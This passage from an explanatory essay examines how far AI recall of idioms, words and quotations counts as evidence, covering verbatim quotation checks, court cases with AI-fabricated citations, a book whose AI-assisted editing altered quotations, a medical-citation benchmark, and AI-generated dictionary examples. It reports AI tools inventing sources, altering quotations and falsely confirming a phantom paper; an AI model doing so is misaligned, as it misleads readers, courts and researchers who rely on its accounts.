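The measures separated famous names from obscure real names about as well as they separated famous names from invented ones. This is a serious limitation for existence claims, because an unfamiliar name may be invented or may belong to a lower-league footballer whom few people have written about.

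A follow-up, *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026), used 1,200 real names, ranked by how often people viewed their Polish Wikipedia pages, and 240 invented ones. In models adapted to Polish, the familiarity score rose with popularity. In the Gemma 4 and Qwen3 models, it hardly rose with popularity but still separated real names from invented ones. Those models' training data may have included even the obscure names, or the score may have picked up some other feature that the invented names shared. Brzezinka matched the names for length, which rules out the simplest such feature.

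Only one of the twelve models, Gemma-4-12B, declined to answer on its own. Brzezinka could adjust the model's familiarity signal to raise its refusals about well-known names from 24% to 100%, or to lower its refusals about unknown names from 73% to 0%. So a model can have a usable signal, but whether it admits ignorance depends on how later training taught it to use that signal.

None of these experiments tested proverbs or idioms. The song and film titles are encouraging, because changing one word of a title is much like changing the moon to the sun in the Persian proverb. But a model can interpret a badger saying from the ordinary meanings of the words, without the stored facts it needs to say when a player was born. A weak familiarity signal might therefore be less likely to stop it from answering.

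Even a reliable signal for phrases would measure how much a model had been exposed to a phrase, not whether people use it. "Had the radish" might look unfamiliar because few people outside Vermont write it. The badger sentence might look familiar to a newer model because so many journalists mentioned it, and a popular misquotation might look more familiar than the original. A proper test would need to include local sayings and famous misquotations along with well-known proverbs and newly invented phrases.

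### Where recall does track usage

A model's recall is more accurate on questions about common words. Mark Davies's *CORPORA AND AI / LLMs* compares the judgements of GPT-4o and Gemini with counts from large corpora, mainly one of about 475 million words of American English from the 1820s to the 2010s. Both models are now old, but the pattern of their mistakes is still informative.

Davies chose 36 adjectives that had become rarer, stayed level or become more common over about a century, and asked GPT-4o and Gemini which was which. GPT-4o's answers differed from the corpus on 2 adjectives and Gemini's on 5, while guessing would have got about 24 wrong. Evidence about such words is spread over thousands of texts, so a model doesn't have to remember any one text.

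The models were much worse at identifying recent declines. Of eight adjectives that had become rarer in online news since 2010, GPT-4o identified two and Gemini one. They classified "inept" and "hypocritical" as having become more common. Davies suspects that they don't adjust for the greater volume of recent text, in which almost any word appears more often. A dictionary editor would correct for this by counting uses per million words.

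The models also had to name the decade in which a word first became much more common. GPT-4o's first answers were off by an average of 14 years for words with an obvious historical date, such as "plutonium", and 28 years for less obvious words, such as "workflow". Gemini's average error rose from 14 years to 32. Davies points out that a model working from real frequencies should do equally well on both kinds of word. The models seem to have been partly reasoning from history. Anyone who knows when scientists discovered plutonium can guess when people began writing about it, without remembering any text that uses the word.

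GPT-4o's general account of phrases was convincing, but its details were poor. When asked which phrases beginning with "smart" had been more common in 2010–2014 than in 2020–2024, it offered "smart cookie", "smart aleck" and "smart remark". None was among the corpus's top twelve, and the first two or three had declined little if at all. GPT-4o also listed "data center" as declining, although its use had increased greatly.

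The models were better at judging words they were given than at producing their own examples. When Davies asked for nouns beginning with t that were more typical of the 1960s and 1970s than of recent decades, about half of each model's fifteen suggestions were unsuitable. Fisher had a similar experience when asking Gemini for words that occur once in *The Lord of the Rings*. Giving a model a phrase and asking about it is safer than asking for a phrase that meets a description.

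GPT-4o described changes in grammar very well, such as the decline of "so as to". But Davies wonders whether it worked these out from usage or repeated an article based on the same corpus used to check its answers. If it repeated an article, its agreement with the corpus is not independent confirmation.

### When recall counts as evidence

A model's "yes, that's an idiom" is evidence to the extent that the model says it more often about real idioms than about invented ones. Suppose a phrase has a 50% chance of being real, and the model accepts 90% of real idioms. If it also accepts 60% of invented ones, its "yes" raises the chance only to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6), or 60%. If it accepts 5% of invented ones, the chance rises to about 95%. How confidently the model words its answer doesn't affect this calculation. The acceptance rates have to come from tests on similar phrases, since a model that is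 reliable about famous proverbs may be very unreliable about local ones.

Asking a question more than once can expose a guess. Kalai and colleagues asked several chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got a different wrong expansion from each, including "Perfect Guard Group Buy". In their 2026 paper, they had four leading models answer each of 4,326 factual questions twice and withhold the answer if the two replies disagreed. This reduced errors but also removed some correct answers. Brzezinka found that comparing five answers often identified wrong ones better than the familiarity signal did.

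But agreement is weaker evidence than disagreement. Ten answers from one model all come from the same parameters, and two companies' models may have learned the same mistake from the same websites. If they all credit the golf joke to Twain, their agreement is about as informative as agreement among several quotation collections that copied one another.

If a model has a good record, its recall of a common word or a famous proverb is real evidence, and often enough for casual purposes. Its recall of a rare quotation, a page number or a first use is only a lead, but it can still be useful if it gives a researcher something to check quickly or another wording to search for.

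Like a dictionary entry, a recalled citation is only a claim that an attestation exists, even when it is correct. If Shapiro had opened the first volume of the *African Repository* to page 14 and found the sentence there, the printed page would have been the attestation.

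## What a retrieved source and an exact match can prove

ChatGPT's three citations for "promised land" named a real journal, but according to Ben Zimmer none of them was legitimate. Such a citation implies that the source exists, that it contains the quoted words, that the person named said them, and that they support the accompanying statement. A reader can test each of these claims separately.

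A reader can check that a source exists by searching a catalogue or, if the reference is precise, by turning to the page. The Boston marriage record that ChatGPT supplied failed this check. But passing it is only weak evidence that the quotation is real, because a model can recall the name of a well-known journal or court case much more easily than a sentence from inside it.

In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a brief made an argument about adding documents to an administrative record, the file of material behind an agency's decision. It attributed the words "may exist" to a real decision, *Ohio Valley*, but the federal court found neither those words nor the brief's premise in it. The brief also quoted *Dow AgroSciences*, another real case. That case concerns whether a court may review one agency's opinion to another and doesn't involve adding to a record, so even an accurate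 quotation from it would have been doubtful support.

An AI should check separately who is speaking, because documents often quote other people. A search for "justice delayed is justice denied" would find an exact match in J. E. Morse's 1842 article, but Morse was quoting the saying. Judges also often set out an argument before rejecting it, so a quotation from that part of an opinion gives the losing side's view.

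The same words can support one claim but not another. *WIRED*'s article is evidence that the magazine printed "a loose dog won't surf" as a made-up idiom, but not that English speakers say it.

### How a verbatim check works

A verbatim check is a program's test that a quoted string occurs in the named source. Comparing strings is easy for a computer, so the main decision is which differences to forgive. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, a test of how well language models quote medical guidelines, spell out their rules:

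1. The program takes the quotation and finds the section of the guideline that the model cited.
2. It looks for the quotation in that section, character for character. If it finds it, the quotation passes.
3. Otherwise it normalises both texts. It puts special characters into a standard form, changes capitals to small letters, makes curly quotation marks and the various dashes uniform, reduces each run of spaces to one, and strips out reference numbers, bullets and table formatting. Then it looks again.
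4. If the quotation contains an ellipsis, the program splits it there and looks for each fragment. The fragments must occur in their original order. The program ignores any shorter than ten characters, and at least two must remain.

Normalising text prevents a curly apostrophe from causing a false rejection, but too much normalising can cause a false match. Step 3 leaves the spaces in "D or d", the source of the ghost word "dord". A program that deleted all spaces would match the two.

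The ellipsis rule is riskier. Suppose a source contains the sentence "The editors found no evidence that people outside Vermont use the phrase." A model quotes it as "The editors found … that people outside Vermont use the phrase." Both fragments are long enough and in the right order, so the quotation passes, although it reverses the meaning. As Zhang and colleagues describe the rule, even "The editors found … proof … that people outside Vermont use the phrase" would pass. The program ignores "proof", which isn't in the source, because it has only five letters.

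This had almost no effect on their results, since most of the models they tested hardly used ellipses. Banning ellipses wouldn't solve the problem either, because "People outside Vermont use the phrase" exactly matches the end of the same sentence, apart from the capital letter. A better rule would require quoting whole sentences and showing the reader the sentences on either side.

A real quotation can also fail the check. A scanning error such as "juftice" for "justice" will make the check reject a quotation copied accurately from the printed page. The sentence about the "detestable Frenchman" would fail against the first edition of *The Waves* if a reader had copied it from a modern edition that fills the gap. A pass or a failure therefore shows only whether a quotation matches one copy of a text, and the quality of that copy has to be judged separately.

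### Quotations that AI altered

Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth: How AI Reshapes Reality* came out in May 2026. Five days later Ben Mullin, a *New York Times* reporter, called to ask about a quotation from an anonymous researcher at DARPA, the US military's research agency. The *Times* found more than half a dozen fake or misattributed quotations in the book, Dupré reports in *Book About AI’s Effects on the “Future of Truth” Found to Contain*. Rosenbaum (2026) later put the number that didn't hold up at 26 in *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*.

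The book has more than 400 citations and went through five rounds of editing, with over 4,000 tracked changes. Rosenbaum used AI to organise research, summarise documents and refine language. He writes that dead links and false reference numbers were easy to catch, but that some errors that read cleanly remained. He says the AI had also "fixed" some of the quotations.

An altered quotation is harder to notice than an invented one because the speaker and subject are right, and an editor who looks up the passage will find something very similar. A verbatim check would catch the change if the program had the source, which for an interview means a recording or an accurate transcript.

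Rosenbaum's explanation is plausible, and comparing his drafts could test it. If an early draft has a speaker's real words and a later one doesn't, the change happened during editing. If the false wording was there from the start, the cause was something else, such as a bad summary.

A quotation with a wrong citation may be invented or genuine. The technology journalist Kara Swisher never said the line credited to her in a book about AI and truth. According to Vibe Graveyard's *Book about AI and truth shipped with fake AI-generated quotes* (2026), quotations credited to the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett were not in the work cited and were wrong in substance. A line from the technology writer Meredith Broussard was apparently genuine, but it came from a 2023 interview, not the book cited. A verbatim check against the cited books would reject both the Barrett and Broussard quotations, so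 a quotation that fails the check needs a wider search before anyone calls it invented.

For the new edition, Rosenbaum corrected the Swisher quotation and confirmed it with Swisher by text message. Her confirmation is good evidence that she stands by the words, but it is a poor substitute for finding where she said them. People can be wrong about the origin of their own words, as Anne Rice was when she credited a sentence of her own to Kafka.

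Rosenbaum's article about the episode also has an attribution problem. He asked ChatGPT to clarify OpenAI's position on truth and printed a sentence from the reply, credited to "ChatGPT, OpenAI". The wording may be exact, but a chatbot's answer isn't a statement by the company that makes it.

### From quotations to pointers

GopherCite, which DeepMind introduced in 2022, was an early language model trained to support its answers with verified quotations. A model that retypes a passage can get it wrong, so some later systems have the model point to the passage instead. In LongCite, a 2025 system described by Zhang and colleagues, the model points to the supporting sentences in a document supplied with the question. Software can then copy those sentences for the reader, so the wording will be as accurate as the document. The model can still point to the wrong sentence, or to one in which someone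 else is speaking.

Much of the research uses less precise citations. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation* (Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, 2025) reviews 134 papers on linking AI-written text to evidence. The evidence was a whole document in 43% of the studies, a paragraph in 40% and a single sentence in 12%. Only 13% of the papers aimed to quote. A link to a whole book is nearly useless for showing that a phrase exists, because the reader still has to search the book for it.

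The survey also separates systems that retrieve documents before answering from those that write an answer and then look for sources. The second kind made up 18% of the approaches that used outside evidence. A source found afterwards can support a statement, but it isn't where the statement came from. Searching afterwards is also risky with invented sayings. Once a system has written that the badger idiom comes from badger baiting, a search for support will find plenty of pages about badger baiting, whether or not anyone has used the idiom.

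When a model answers from recall, it has no supplied document to cite. But if the developer has published the training text, a program can search it for sequences of words from the model's answer. The Allen Institute for AI offers such a tool, OLMoTrace, for its own open models.

A match in training text can lead to an attestation. A sentence from a 1998 magazine is equally good evidence whether a researcher finds it in training text or in a library, but the match has to come with the magazine's name, its date and the whole sentence. A report that a string occurs forty times includes none of these details, and the matches could all be copies of one page or articles about a made-up idiom.

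A match also doesn't prove that the model learned the words from that document. It may have learned them from another copy, and it can produce a short phrase of common words without having seen the whole phrase anywhere.

Finding no match can be more informative, because the training text is a closed collection. If a careful search shows that a long quotation isn't in it, and nobody supplied the quotation in the conversation, the model didn't reproduce it word for word from training. If Shapiro had been able to search ChatGPT's training text for the *African Repository* sentences, he could have learned whether the model might have reproduced them from there.

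### Taking the quotation marks off

A verbatim check covers only text presented as a quotation, so deleting the quotation marks is enough to avoid it. This happened in *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware Court of Chancery dispute over the advance payment of legal fees.

In *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*, the plaintiffs filed a brief on January 22, 2026. Five days later the defendants told the court that the brief contained fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and invented statements of law. The next day the plaintiffs' counsel admitted that they had used generative AI to revise the text and had not verified the citations. They also filed a corrected brief. Vice Chancellor Lori Will (2026) found that the correction had "merely deleted quotation marks" and kept the fabricated law. Counsel insisted in a further letter that the authorities were real and supported the arguments.

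One of those authorities was *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.*, a real 2002 decision. The corrected brief cited it for the principle that fiduciaries, people with a legal duty to act for someone else, almost always have financial interests aligned with the organisations they serve. According to Will, *Perconti* is about using corporate funds for personal benefit and doesn't contain that idea. Only someone who read the decision could have seen the problem, because a catalogue search would have found the case and a verbatim check would have had no quotation to test.

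Will had required this kind of reading before. After a litigant used generative AI in *An v. Archblock*, Will ordered the litigant in April 2025 to certify that each legal citation was accurate and that the authority stood for the proposition cited.

The July order in *Leiske* required the lawyer who had signed the brief to explain why the quotation marks had been removed but the propositions kept. The lawyer and the firm, Richards, Layton & Finger, apologised and asked the court not to impose sanctions, as Law360's *Richards Layton Apologizes For AI Errors In Chancery Case* reports. In its sanctions opinion of November 13, the court ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 and did not penalise the firm, according to Bureau of AI's *Delaware Chancery Court fined a Richards Layton & Finger attorney $2,500* (2026).

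*Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026), by a commentator on chatbot failures, gives the fullest account of how the errors got into the brief. The lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and was leading a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool, which he used to help draft and condense arguments. He left the citation checking to a junior lawyer and a paralegal. Having a search tool evidently did not ensure that the brief described the cases correctly.

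The Bureau of AI keeps a register of AI incidents, supports each listed fact with words quoted from a source, and automatically checks its summaries against those sources. Its entry on *Leiske* has one source, a Law360 article, and wrongly states that nobody has reported what the errors were. Will had described them in detail in July. The Law360 article may well not have mentioned them, but an omission from one article can't support a claim about all reporting.

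A bad citation also doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong. On February 2, already aware of the errors, Will had rejected the defendants' objections and upheld the ruling that the plaintiffs' brief defended.

### Accurate quotations that prove too little

Zhang and colleagues measured how often language models give accurate quotations that don't support everything the models say. They used three guidelines from the American Heart Association (on high blood pressure, cholesterol and preventing cardiovascular disease) and one from the American Diabetes Association. GPT-4o mini wrote three questions for each of 74 subsections, 222 in total: a request for a fact, a question about one patient's case, and a question about how to discuss the options with a patient.

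Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, selected relevant sections once for each question, and all fourteen models under test received the same selection. They were told to answer in two or three short sentences using only those sections, and to follow each clinical claim with a marker containing the section's label and a short quotation copied from it.

The researchers removed the markers, split the answers into sentences, and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash pick out those that made a clinical claim. They then counted how many claims had a citation, how many had at least one quotation that passed the verbatim check, and how many had quotations that supported every point. DeepSeek-V4-Flash also judged the support, seeing only the question, the claim and its quotations. All the percentages below are shares of a model's claims:

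| Model | Claims | With a citation | With a verbatim quotation | Fully supported by quotations | Fully supported after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 568 | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 536 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 612 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 535 | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 581 | 100.0% | 99.8% | 66.8% | 90.0% |
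| GPT-5.4 mini | 433 | 100.0% | 96.5% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 522 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 59.2% | 91.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 658 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 657 | 95.0% | 94.5% | 36.4% | 86.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 724 | 92.1% | 90.2% | 36.3% | 81.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 661 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 345 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 631 | 66.1% | 55.2% | 21.1% | 43.3% |
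| GPT-4.1 mini | 570 | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The stronger models copy quotations almost without error. All 1,065 of Claude Opus 5's quotations passed the verbatim check, and all but 0.5% were exact to the character. But of the 645 claims they accompanied, the quotations fully supported 244, partly supported 399, and did not support 2.

Usually, the fault was that a model added a detail missing from the quotation. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily, from 12 weeks of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of preeclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. The quotation includes the dose and the purpose but not the 12 weeks. It also starts at "should be counseled", so a reader can't tell which patients the guideline means. Less often, a model made a weak recommendation stronger or applied a recommendation to too many people.

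The last column of the table comes from a recovery test on claims that quotations only partly supported because of an added detail. Opus 5 had 345 of these. The researchers showed DeepSeek-V4-Flash each claim with all the sections that the tested model had read, and asked it to copy out a passage stating the missing part. If the passage passed the verbatim check, the claim counted as recovered. For Opus 5, 316 of the 345 were recovered, and 244 + 316 is 560, or 85.1% of its 658 claims. So most of the missing evidence was apparently in the guidelines, but Opus 5 hadn't quoted it.

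The 85.1% may be somewhat high, though, because the program confirmed only that each recovered passage was in the guideline. The model that picked the passage also judged whether it supplied the missing support.

Opus 5's 37.1% is probably too low. Two authors labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotations. They agreed with DeepSeek-V4-Flash on all 30 pairs it had labelled fully supported, but of the 30 it had labelled partly supported, one author thought 4 were fully supported and the other thought 5. If the same proportion held for Opus 5's partly supported claims, its score would be about 46%, though 30 cases drawn from many models are weak evidence for that correction. Opus 5 also scored higher, at 43.4% and 43.2%, when the researchers repeated the whole test. GPT-5.4 scored 81.3% and 78.5% in its repeats, so the gap between them remained large.

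Some of the gap arises because Opus 5 writes longer claims, which contain more for a quotation to support. Just over half of its claims with verbatim quotations were at least 35 words long, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But even among claims under 25 words, the quotations fully supported 59.3% of Opus 5's claims, compared with 81.0% of GPT-5.4's.

The results also depended on the instructions, which originally asked for a "SHORT verbatim passage". When the researchers asked instead for a passage supporting every point of the claim, Opus 5 rose to 54.0% and GPT-5.4 to 88.2%, and quotations across all the models became about a quarter longer. A claim can be right even when its quotation is inadequate, so the original figure doesn't mean that Opus 5 made up most of its medical advice. A fully supported claim can also be wrong if the guideline is out of date.

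An answer about a phrase can fail in the same way. The sentence "'Had the radish' is a Vermont idiom, from farming, for something worn out" makes claims about the phrase's place, origin and meaning. A dictionary entry that defines the phrase and marks it as local to Vermont supports only the place and the meaning. An accurate quotation from that entry would make the whole sentence look well sourced, including the farming origin, which is made up for this example.

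Zhang and colleagues wrote their questions so that the guidelines would contain the answers, which they describe as close to a best case. An invented saying is closer to the worst case because there is no original to retrieve. The models had instructions to say they couldn't find guidance when the sections contained none, but questions with answers in the guidelines would rarely call for that reply.

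## When the evidence is copied or machine-made

A verbatim check passes any sentence that appears in the cited source, whoever or whatever wrote it. In July 2024 it would have passed three quotations for the French noun "apeurance" in the online dictionary La langue française. The dictionary credited them to Henri de la Fontel, Claire Valmont and Étienne Lebrun, none of whom exists. An OpenAI model had generated the sentences.

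Poix and Shevchenko, in *The challenge of AI-generated neology*, a paper for the eLex 2025 conference on electronic dictionaries, describe coming across the quotations by accident. Poix had been studying French nouns that end in -ance, a suffix that has become productive again this century. She and another colleague had taken 450 of these nouns from five dictionaries and corpora and picked out about fifteen recent coinages. "Apeurance" looked like a good candidate. It comes from the verb "apeurer", to frighten, whose usual noun is "apeurement". Poix and Shevchenko wanted to know whether people used the new noun for causing fear, for feeling it, or for both, so they looked for sentences containing it. They found six:

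| Date | Where it appeared | Who wrote it | An attestation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1930 | *Voyage au Maroc*, a travel book | Jules Peumery | Yes |
| 2013 | Wiktionnaire, the French Wiktionary | An anonymous contributor | No, unless someone finds a source |
| 2016 | *Vers de Vie*, a book of verse | Stéphane Vasseur | Yes |
| Seen in July 2024 | La langue française (three sentences) | An AI model, under invented names | No |

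Peumery writes that in one place he sees, observes and reflects, while elsewhere "c'est l'éternelle apeurance". Vasseur's line has "Il n'est pas d'apeurance", and he may well have made the word up to echo "souffrance", which is in the same position two lines earlier. Both men use the word to convey meaning, in books that a reader can find and date. But Poix and Shevchenko could not tell from either passage whether it means causing fear or feeling it, so a strict editor might object that the uses convey too little meaning. Even if both count, the English Wiktionary requires three uses for a language as well documented as French. Poix and Shevchenko call "apeurance" an occasionalism, a word coined for one particular purpose, and think it unlikely to spread. The two books are 86 years apart, which also suggests that the two men invented the word separately.

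The Wiktionnaire sentence is about a pit bull whose "grande apeurance" made more than one intruder back away. It is by far the clearest of the six, since the dog causes the fear and the intruders feel it. But it explains the word so neatly that somebody probably wrote it for that purpose, and Wiktionnaire gives no author or source for it. DeepL, a translation program, translated "apeurance" here as the dog's "stamina", though it had translated the word as "fear" in Peumery's sentence and left it in French in Vasseur's.

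La langue française ended each of its machine-made quotations with a note that it was fictional and generated with the help of artificial intelligence. The site's founder, Nicolas Le Roux, told Poix and Shevchenko in November 2024 that it had used OpenAI's models for less than a year, partly to generate quotations where it had no real ones. The machine-made quotations therefore went to the words with the least evidence, where readers most need to know that there is none. The site has since removed them. Le Roux said they added little, because AI could not always find the right context for a word.

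James Murray also invented example sentences for the first edition of the OED and labelled them as such. But he was an English speaker illustrating words he knew, whereas nothing suggests that the model had been exposed to any real use of "apeurance".

### A Middle English past for "afearance"

Poix and Shevchenko translate "apeurance" as "afearance", from the old English verb "afear". In June 2025 they asked a dictionary tool on Yeschat, an AI chatbot site, for an entry on "afearance" in the style of the Oxford Learner's Dictionaries. The tool produced a pronunciation, two definitions with examples, the label "archaic" and a late Middle English origin.

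The tool began more cautiously when given a slightly different request. It answered that the word was not commonly used or recognised in modern English and would not typically be in the Oxford dictionary, "since it has fallen out of use". The first part is fair, but the reason is unsupported, because a word that never existed would also be missing from the dictionary.

Poix and Shevchenko then accepted the tool's offer of more detail. The new answer described "afearance" as "primarily found in Middle English texts" and largely gone by the 17th century, though possibly surviving in some dialects. It mentioned Chaucer and Shakespeare, with the caveats that the exact word might not appear in the *Canterbury Tales* and that Shakespeare didn't use it. Its only historical quotation, which begins "The afearance of the night before the battle was heavy in their hearts", is headed "From Middle English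 Texts" and has no title, author or date. Apart from "afearance", the sentence is in ordinary modern English, so at best it would be a modernised version of a text that the tool didn't name.

Some of the answer was sound. "Afear" is a real verb, just as badger baiting was a real sport, and -ance does form nouns. Poix and Shevchenko found the result convincing and warn that a reader could easily miss the errors. Their test shows that the tool's answer contained no attested use of "afearance". They report no search of Middle English texts, so the test doesn't prove that no medieval writer used the word.

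Poix and Shevchenko also tested the tool on "merry-go-rounder", which Dickens used in *Oliver Twist* to mean a cause of astonishment. The OED quotes him, but the tool defined the word mainly as someone who keeps changing positions, often in politics or business, and supplied a sentence supposedly from the *Dictionary of American Slang*. They did not check that dictionary, but they found the Dickens passage by searching Google for the word together with the novel's title.

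### Why three copies count once

"Apeurance" has entries in both Wiktionnaire and La langue française, but both go back to one decision by an anonymous Wiktionnaire contributor. Le Roux said that his site, La langue française, took its list of entries from a downloadable copy of Wiktionnaire and removed the proper nouns. Its entry is therefore not a separate judgment that "apeurance" is a word.

The cost of this mistake is easy to work out with odds, the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false. Each new report of a word changes the odds as follows:

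new odds = old odds × P(report, if the word is real) / P(report, if it is not)

Suppose the odds that a word is established start at 1 to 9, a probability of 0.1, and that a source of some kind is five times as likely to report an established word as one that isn't. One such report raises the odds to 5 to 9, a probability of 5/14, or about 0.36. Three independent reports multiply the starting odds by 5 × 5 × 5 = 125, which raises them to 125 to 9, a probability of 125/134, or about 0.93.

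Suppose that the second and third sources copy everything in the first. Once the word is in the first source, they will include it whether or not anyone uses it. The two probabilities in the fraction are then equal, so each copy multiplies the odds by 1. The result stays at 0.36 however many copies there are.

A source that checks a word before repeating it adds some evidence that the word is real. If it would keep 90% of the real words it finds in the first source and 60% of the false ones, it multiplies the odds by 1.5, which raises the probability from 0.36 to about 0.45. An independent source would raise it to 0.74. Wiktionary's criteria for inclusion simplify this by letting editors count only one of any set of uses that depend on each other.

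### An article that was only a formatting example

Long before ChatGPT, an article that nobody had written received nearly 400 citations because people copied the reference to it. *The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) describes how Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired professor of statistics, came across the reference in the author guidelines of an Elsevier journal: Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, "The art of writing a scientific article", *Journal of Science Communications*, volume 163, pages 51–59, 2000. He had once had a colleague called John van de Geer, so he was curious and looked for the article.

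He couldn't find it. An Italian journal had nearly the same name, but it began only in 2002, and few journals in any such field could have reached volume 163. Elsevier had invented the reference to show authors how to format theirs. Yet on October 24, 2017, Anne-Wil Harzing, a professor of management, searched the Web of Science, a large citation index, and found 398 records of publications citing it.

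Nearly 90% were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those were in Procedia, an Elsevier series for conference proceedings. Harzing found the explanation in a conference's template, a sample paper that authors fill in with their own text. Its sample reference list included the Van der Geer article, and some authors had evidently forgotten to delete it. The mistake affected fewer than 0.5% of nearly 85,000 Procedia papers, but that was still several hundred papers.

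The template doesn't so easily explain the better papers. Harzing could get hold of twelve of the twenty most cited publications in the set. Three listed the phantom reference without citing it in the text, as one would expect of a leftover, and one didn't contain it. The other eight cited it to support a statement on an unrelated subject. Harzing suspects a combination of numbered references, which make such errors hard to see, and a fault in typesetting or proofing software. Numbering alone might even be enough, since the phantom was first in the list in six of the twelve papers, and a leftover first entry could be given the number 1 that the author had meant for another source.

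The 398 citations came from copies of a sample, and whoever wrote the sample was not claiming that the article was real. They would have been overwhelming evidence that the article existed if 398 researchers had each read it and decided to cite it. The count kept rising after the exposure, and Harzing put it at over 500 in a November 2019 update.

AI search can mistake such citations for confirmation that a paper exists. In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025*, the librarian Aaron Tay (2025) examines another non-existent paper, which is credited to two real researchers, Williamson and Piattoeva, and has 43 citations in Google Scholar. When he asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the paper, it replied that the paper existed and pointed to a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes found a social media post exposing the fake, but its answers varied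 with the wording of the question. The model was GPT-5.2, which OpenAI has since replaced.

Some of the papers citing this phantom are dated 2019 and 2021, too early for ChatGPT to be the cause, although Tay notes that they are of such poor quality that the dates may be wrong. He partly blames Google Scholar. When it finds a reference that matches no document in its index, it may create a record from the reference alone, and later citations are then added to that record. This helps people find real books that were never put online, but it also gives invented papers a catalogue entry. Two other indexes, OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar, apparently show only references matched to a known work, which seems safer for any index that AI systems will search.

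### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

An error in processing a text can create a phrase that no one meant to invent. In November 2022, a Russian chemist who uses the pseudonym Paralabrax clathratus noticed "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that doesn't exist, in a published paper and flagged it on PubPeer, a forum for criticism of research. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraudulent papers, searched Google Scholar and found the phrase in more papers, most of which had authors from Iran.

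Magazinov also found a possible origin. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds, Elsevier defends its use* (February 2025) shows a 1959 paper printed in two columns, with "vegetative" in the left column directly opposite "electron microscopy" in the right. Software that read straight across the page would join them into one phrase. Magazinov guessed that an AI model had learned the phrase from such a scan and that other papers had then plagiarised its output.

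Two months later Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, reported two papers from the 1950s that had been scanned this way, along with a different explanation. In Farsi, the words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by one dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a standard technique. The phrase appears in English captions and abstracts in two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. A translation error explains those papers better than a chatbot does, since GPT-3 did not appear until 2020. It also fits a correction by the publisher MDPI, which changed the phrase in another article to "scanning electron microscopy".

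Snoswell and colleagues then gave language models snippets of the original papers to continue. GPT-3 consistently supplied "vegetative electron microscopy", and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still produced it, but the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the models most likely picked up the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. These results are good evidence that the models had learned the phrase, but weaker evidence that they put it into the later papers, because continuing a passage from a particular paper is a much narrower task than writing a new one.

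Google Scholar had 22 papers with the phrase by April 2025. They contain different sentences by different authors, spread over several years, in journals that libraries keep, so a mechanical count would easily reach the three uses Wiktionary requires. But if the authors meant "scanning", these uses are not good evidence of an established term, just as the typesetter's "reciprocalty" was not good evidence that Robert Burton used that word. We also can't treat the papers as independent without knowing which ones copied text. Even authors who never saw each other's work could have made the same mistake because of the same dot.

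Elsevier at first defended the phrase. A spokesperson told Retraction Watch that a journal's editor-in-chief was "content" with it as shorthand for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures". The paper was about cellulose made by bacteria, and Magazinov thought it ridiculous to call that a vegetative structure. Elsevier eventually issued a correction. Like Google with the badger sentence, the editor had mistaken a possible meaning for an established one.

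The Problematic Paper Screener, a program that goes through 130 million articles every week, now flags the phrase as a sign that a paper may be fraudulent or machine-written.

### Invented experts and real speakers

La langue française labelled the three quoted authors as fictitious. If a site laid out like a newspaper printed the same sentences without the labels and described Claire Valmont as a psychologist at a French university, a reader would see three experts using "apeurance" in three different sentences. Those sentences would appear to satisfy Wiktionary's working test of independence, although one model generated all three.

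An AI can check whether the expert exists by looking for them in other sources. If the site names the expert's university, the staff list there should be nearly complete, so a missing name is strong evidence that the attribution is false. Failing to find someone described only as "a psychologist" is much weaker evidence. Even if the named person exists, the quotation may not be genuine, as Kara Swisher's case showed.

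Machine-written sentences can use a word as well as mention it. The chatbot that kept writing "actorive" used it in sentences about grammar, and a reader could work out what it meant. But the sentences had no speaker who had learned the word from other people or belonged to a group that would understand it. They show that a certain model produced the string on a certain date, not that linguists say "actorive". A thousand more sentences from the same model would add about as little evidence of that as a thousand copies of one sentence.

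Someone who reads a machine's draft, keeps an unusual word because it suits the purpose, and publishes the text under their own name has arguably used the word, but not if they publish the draft without reading it. The published text usually looks the same in both cases, so an editor might have to ask the writer. If linguists took up "actorive" after seeing it in a chatbot's answer, their sentences would be attestations, and the chatbot's sentence would be part of the word's history. Poix and Shevchenko knew of no word coined by AI that had spread into general language by 2025, though they wouldn't rule it out.

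### Counting words on a web that machines help to write

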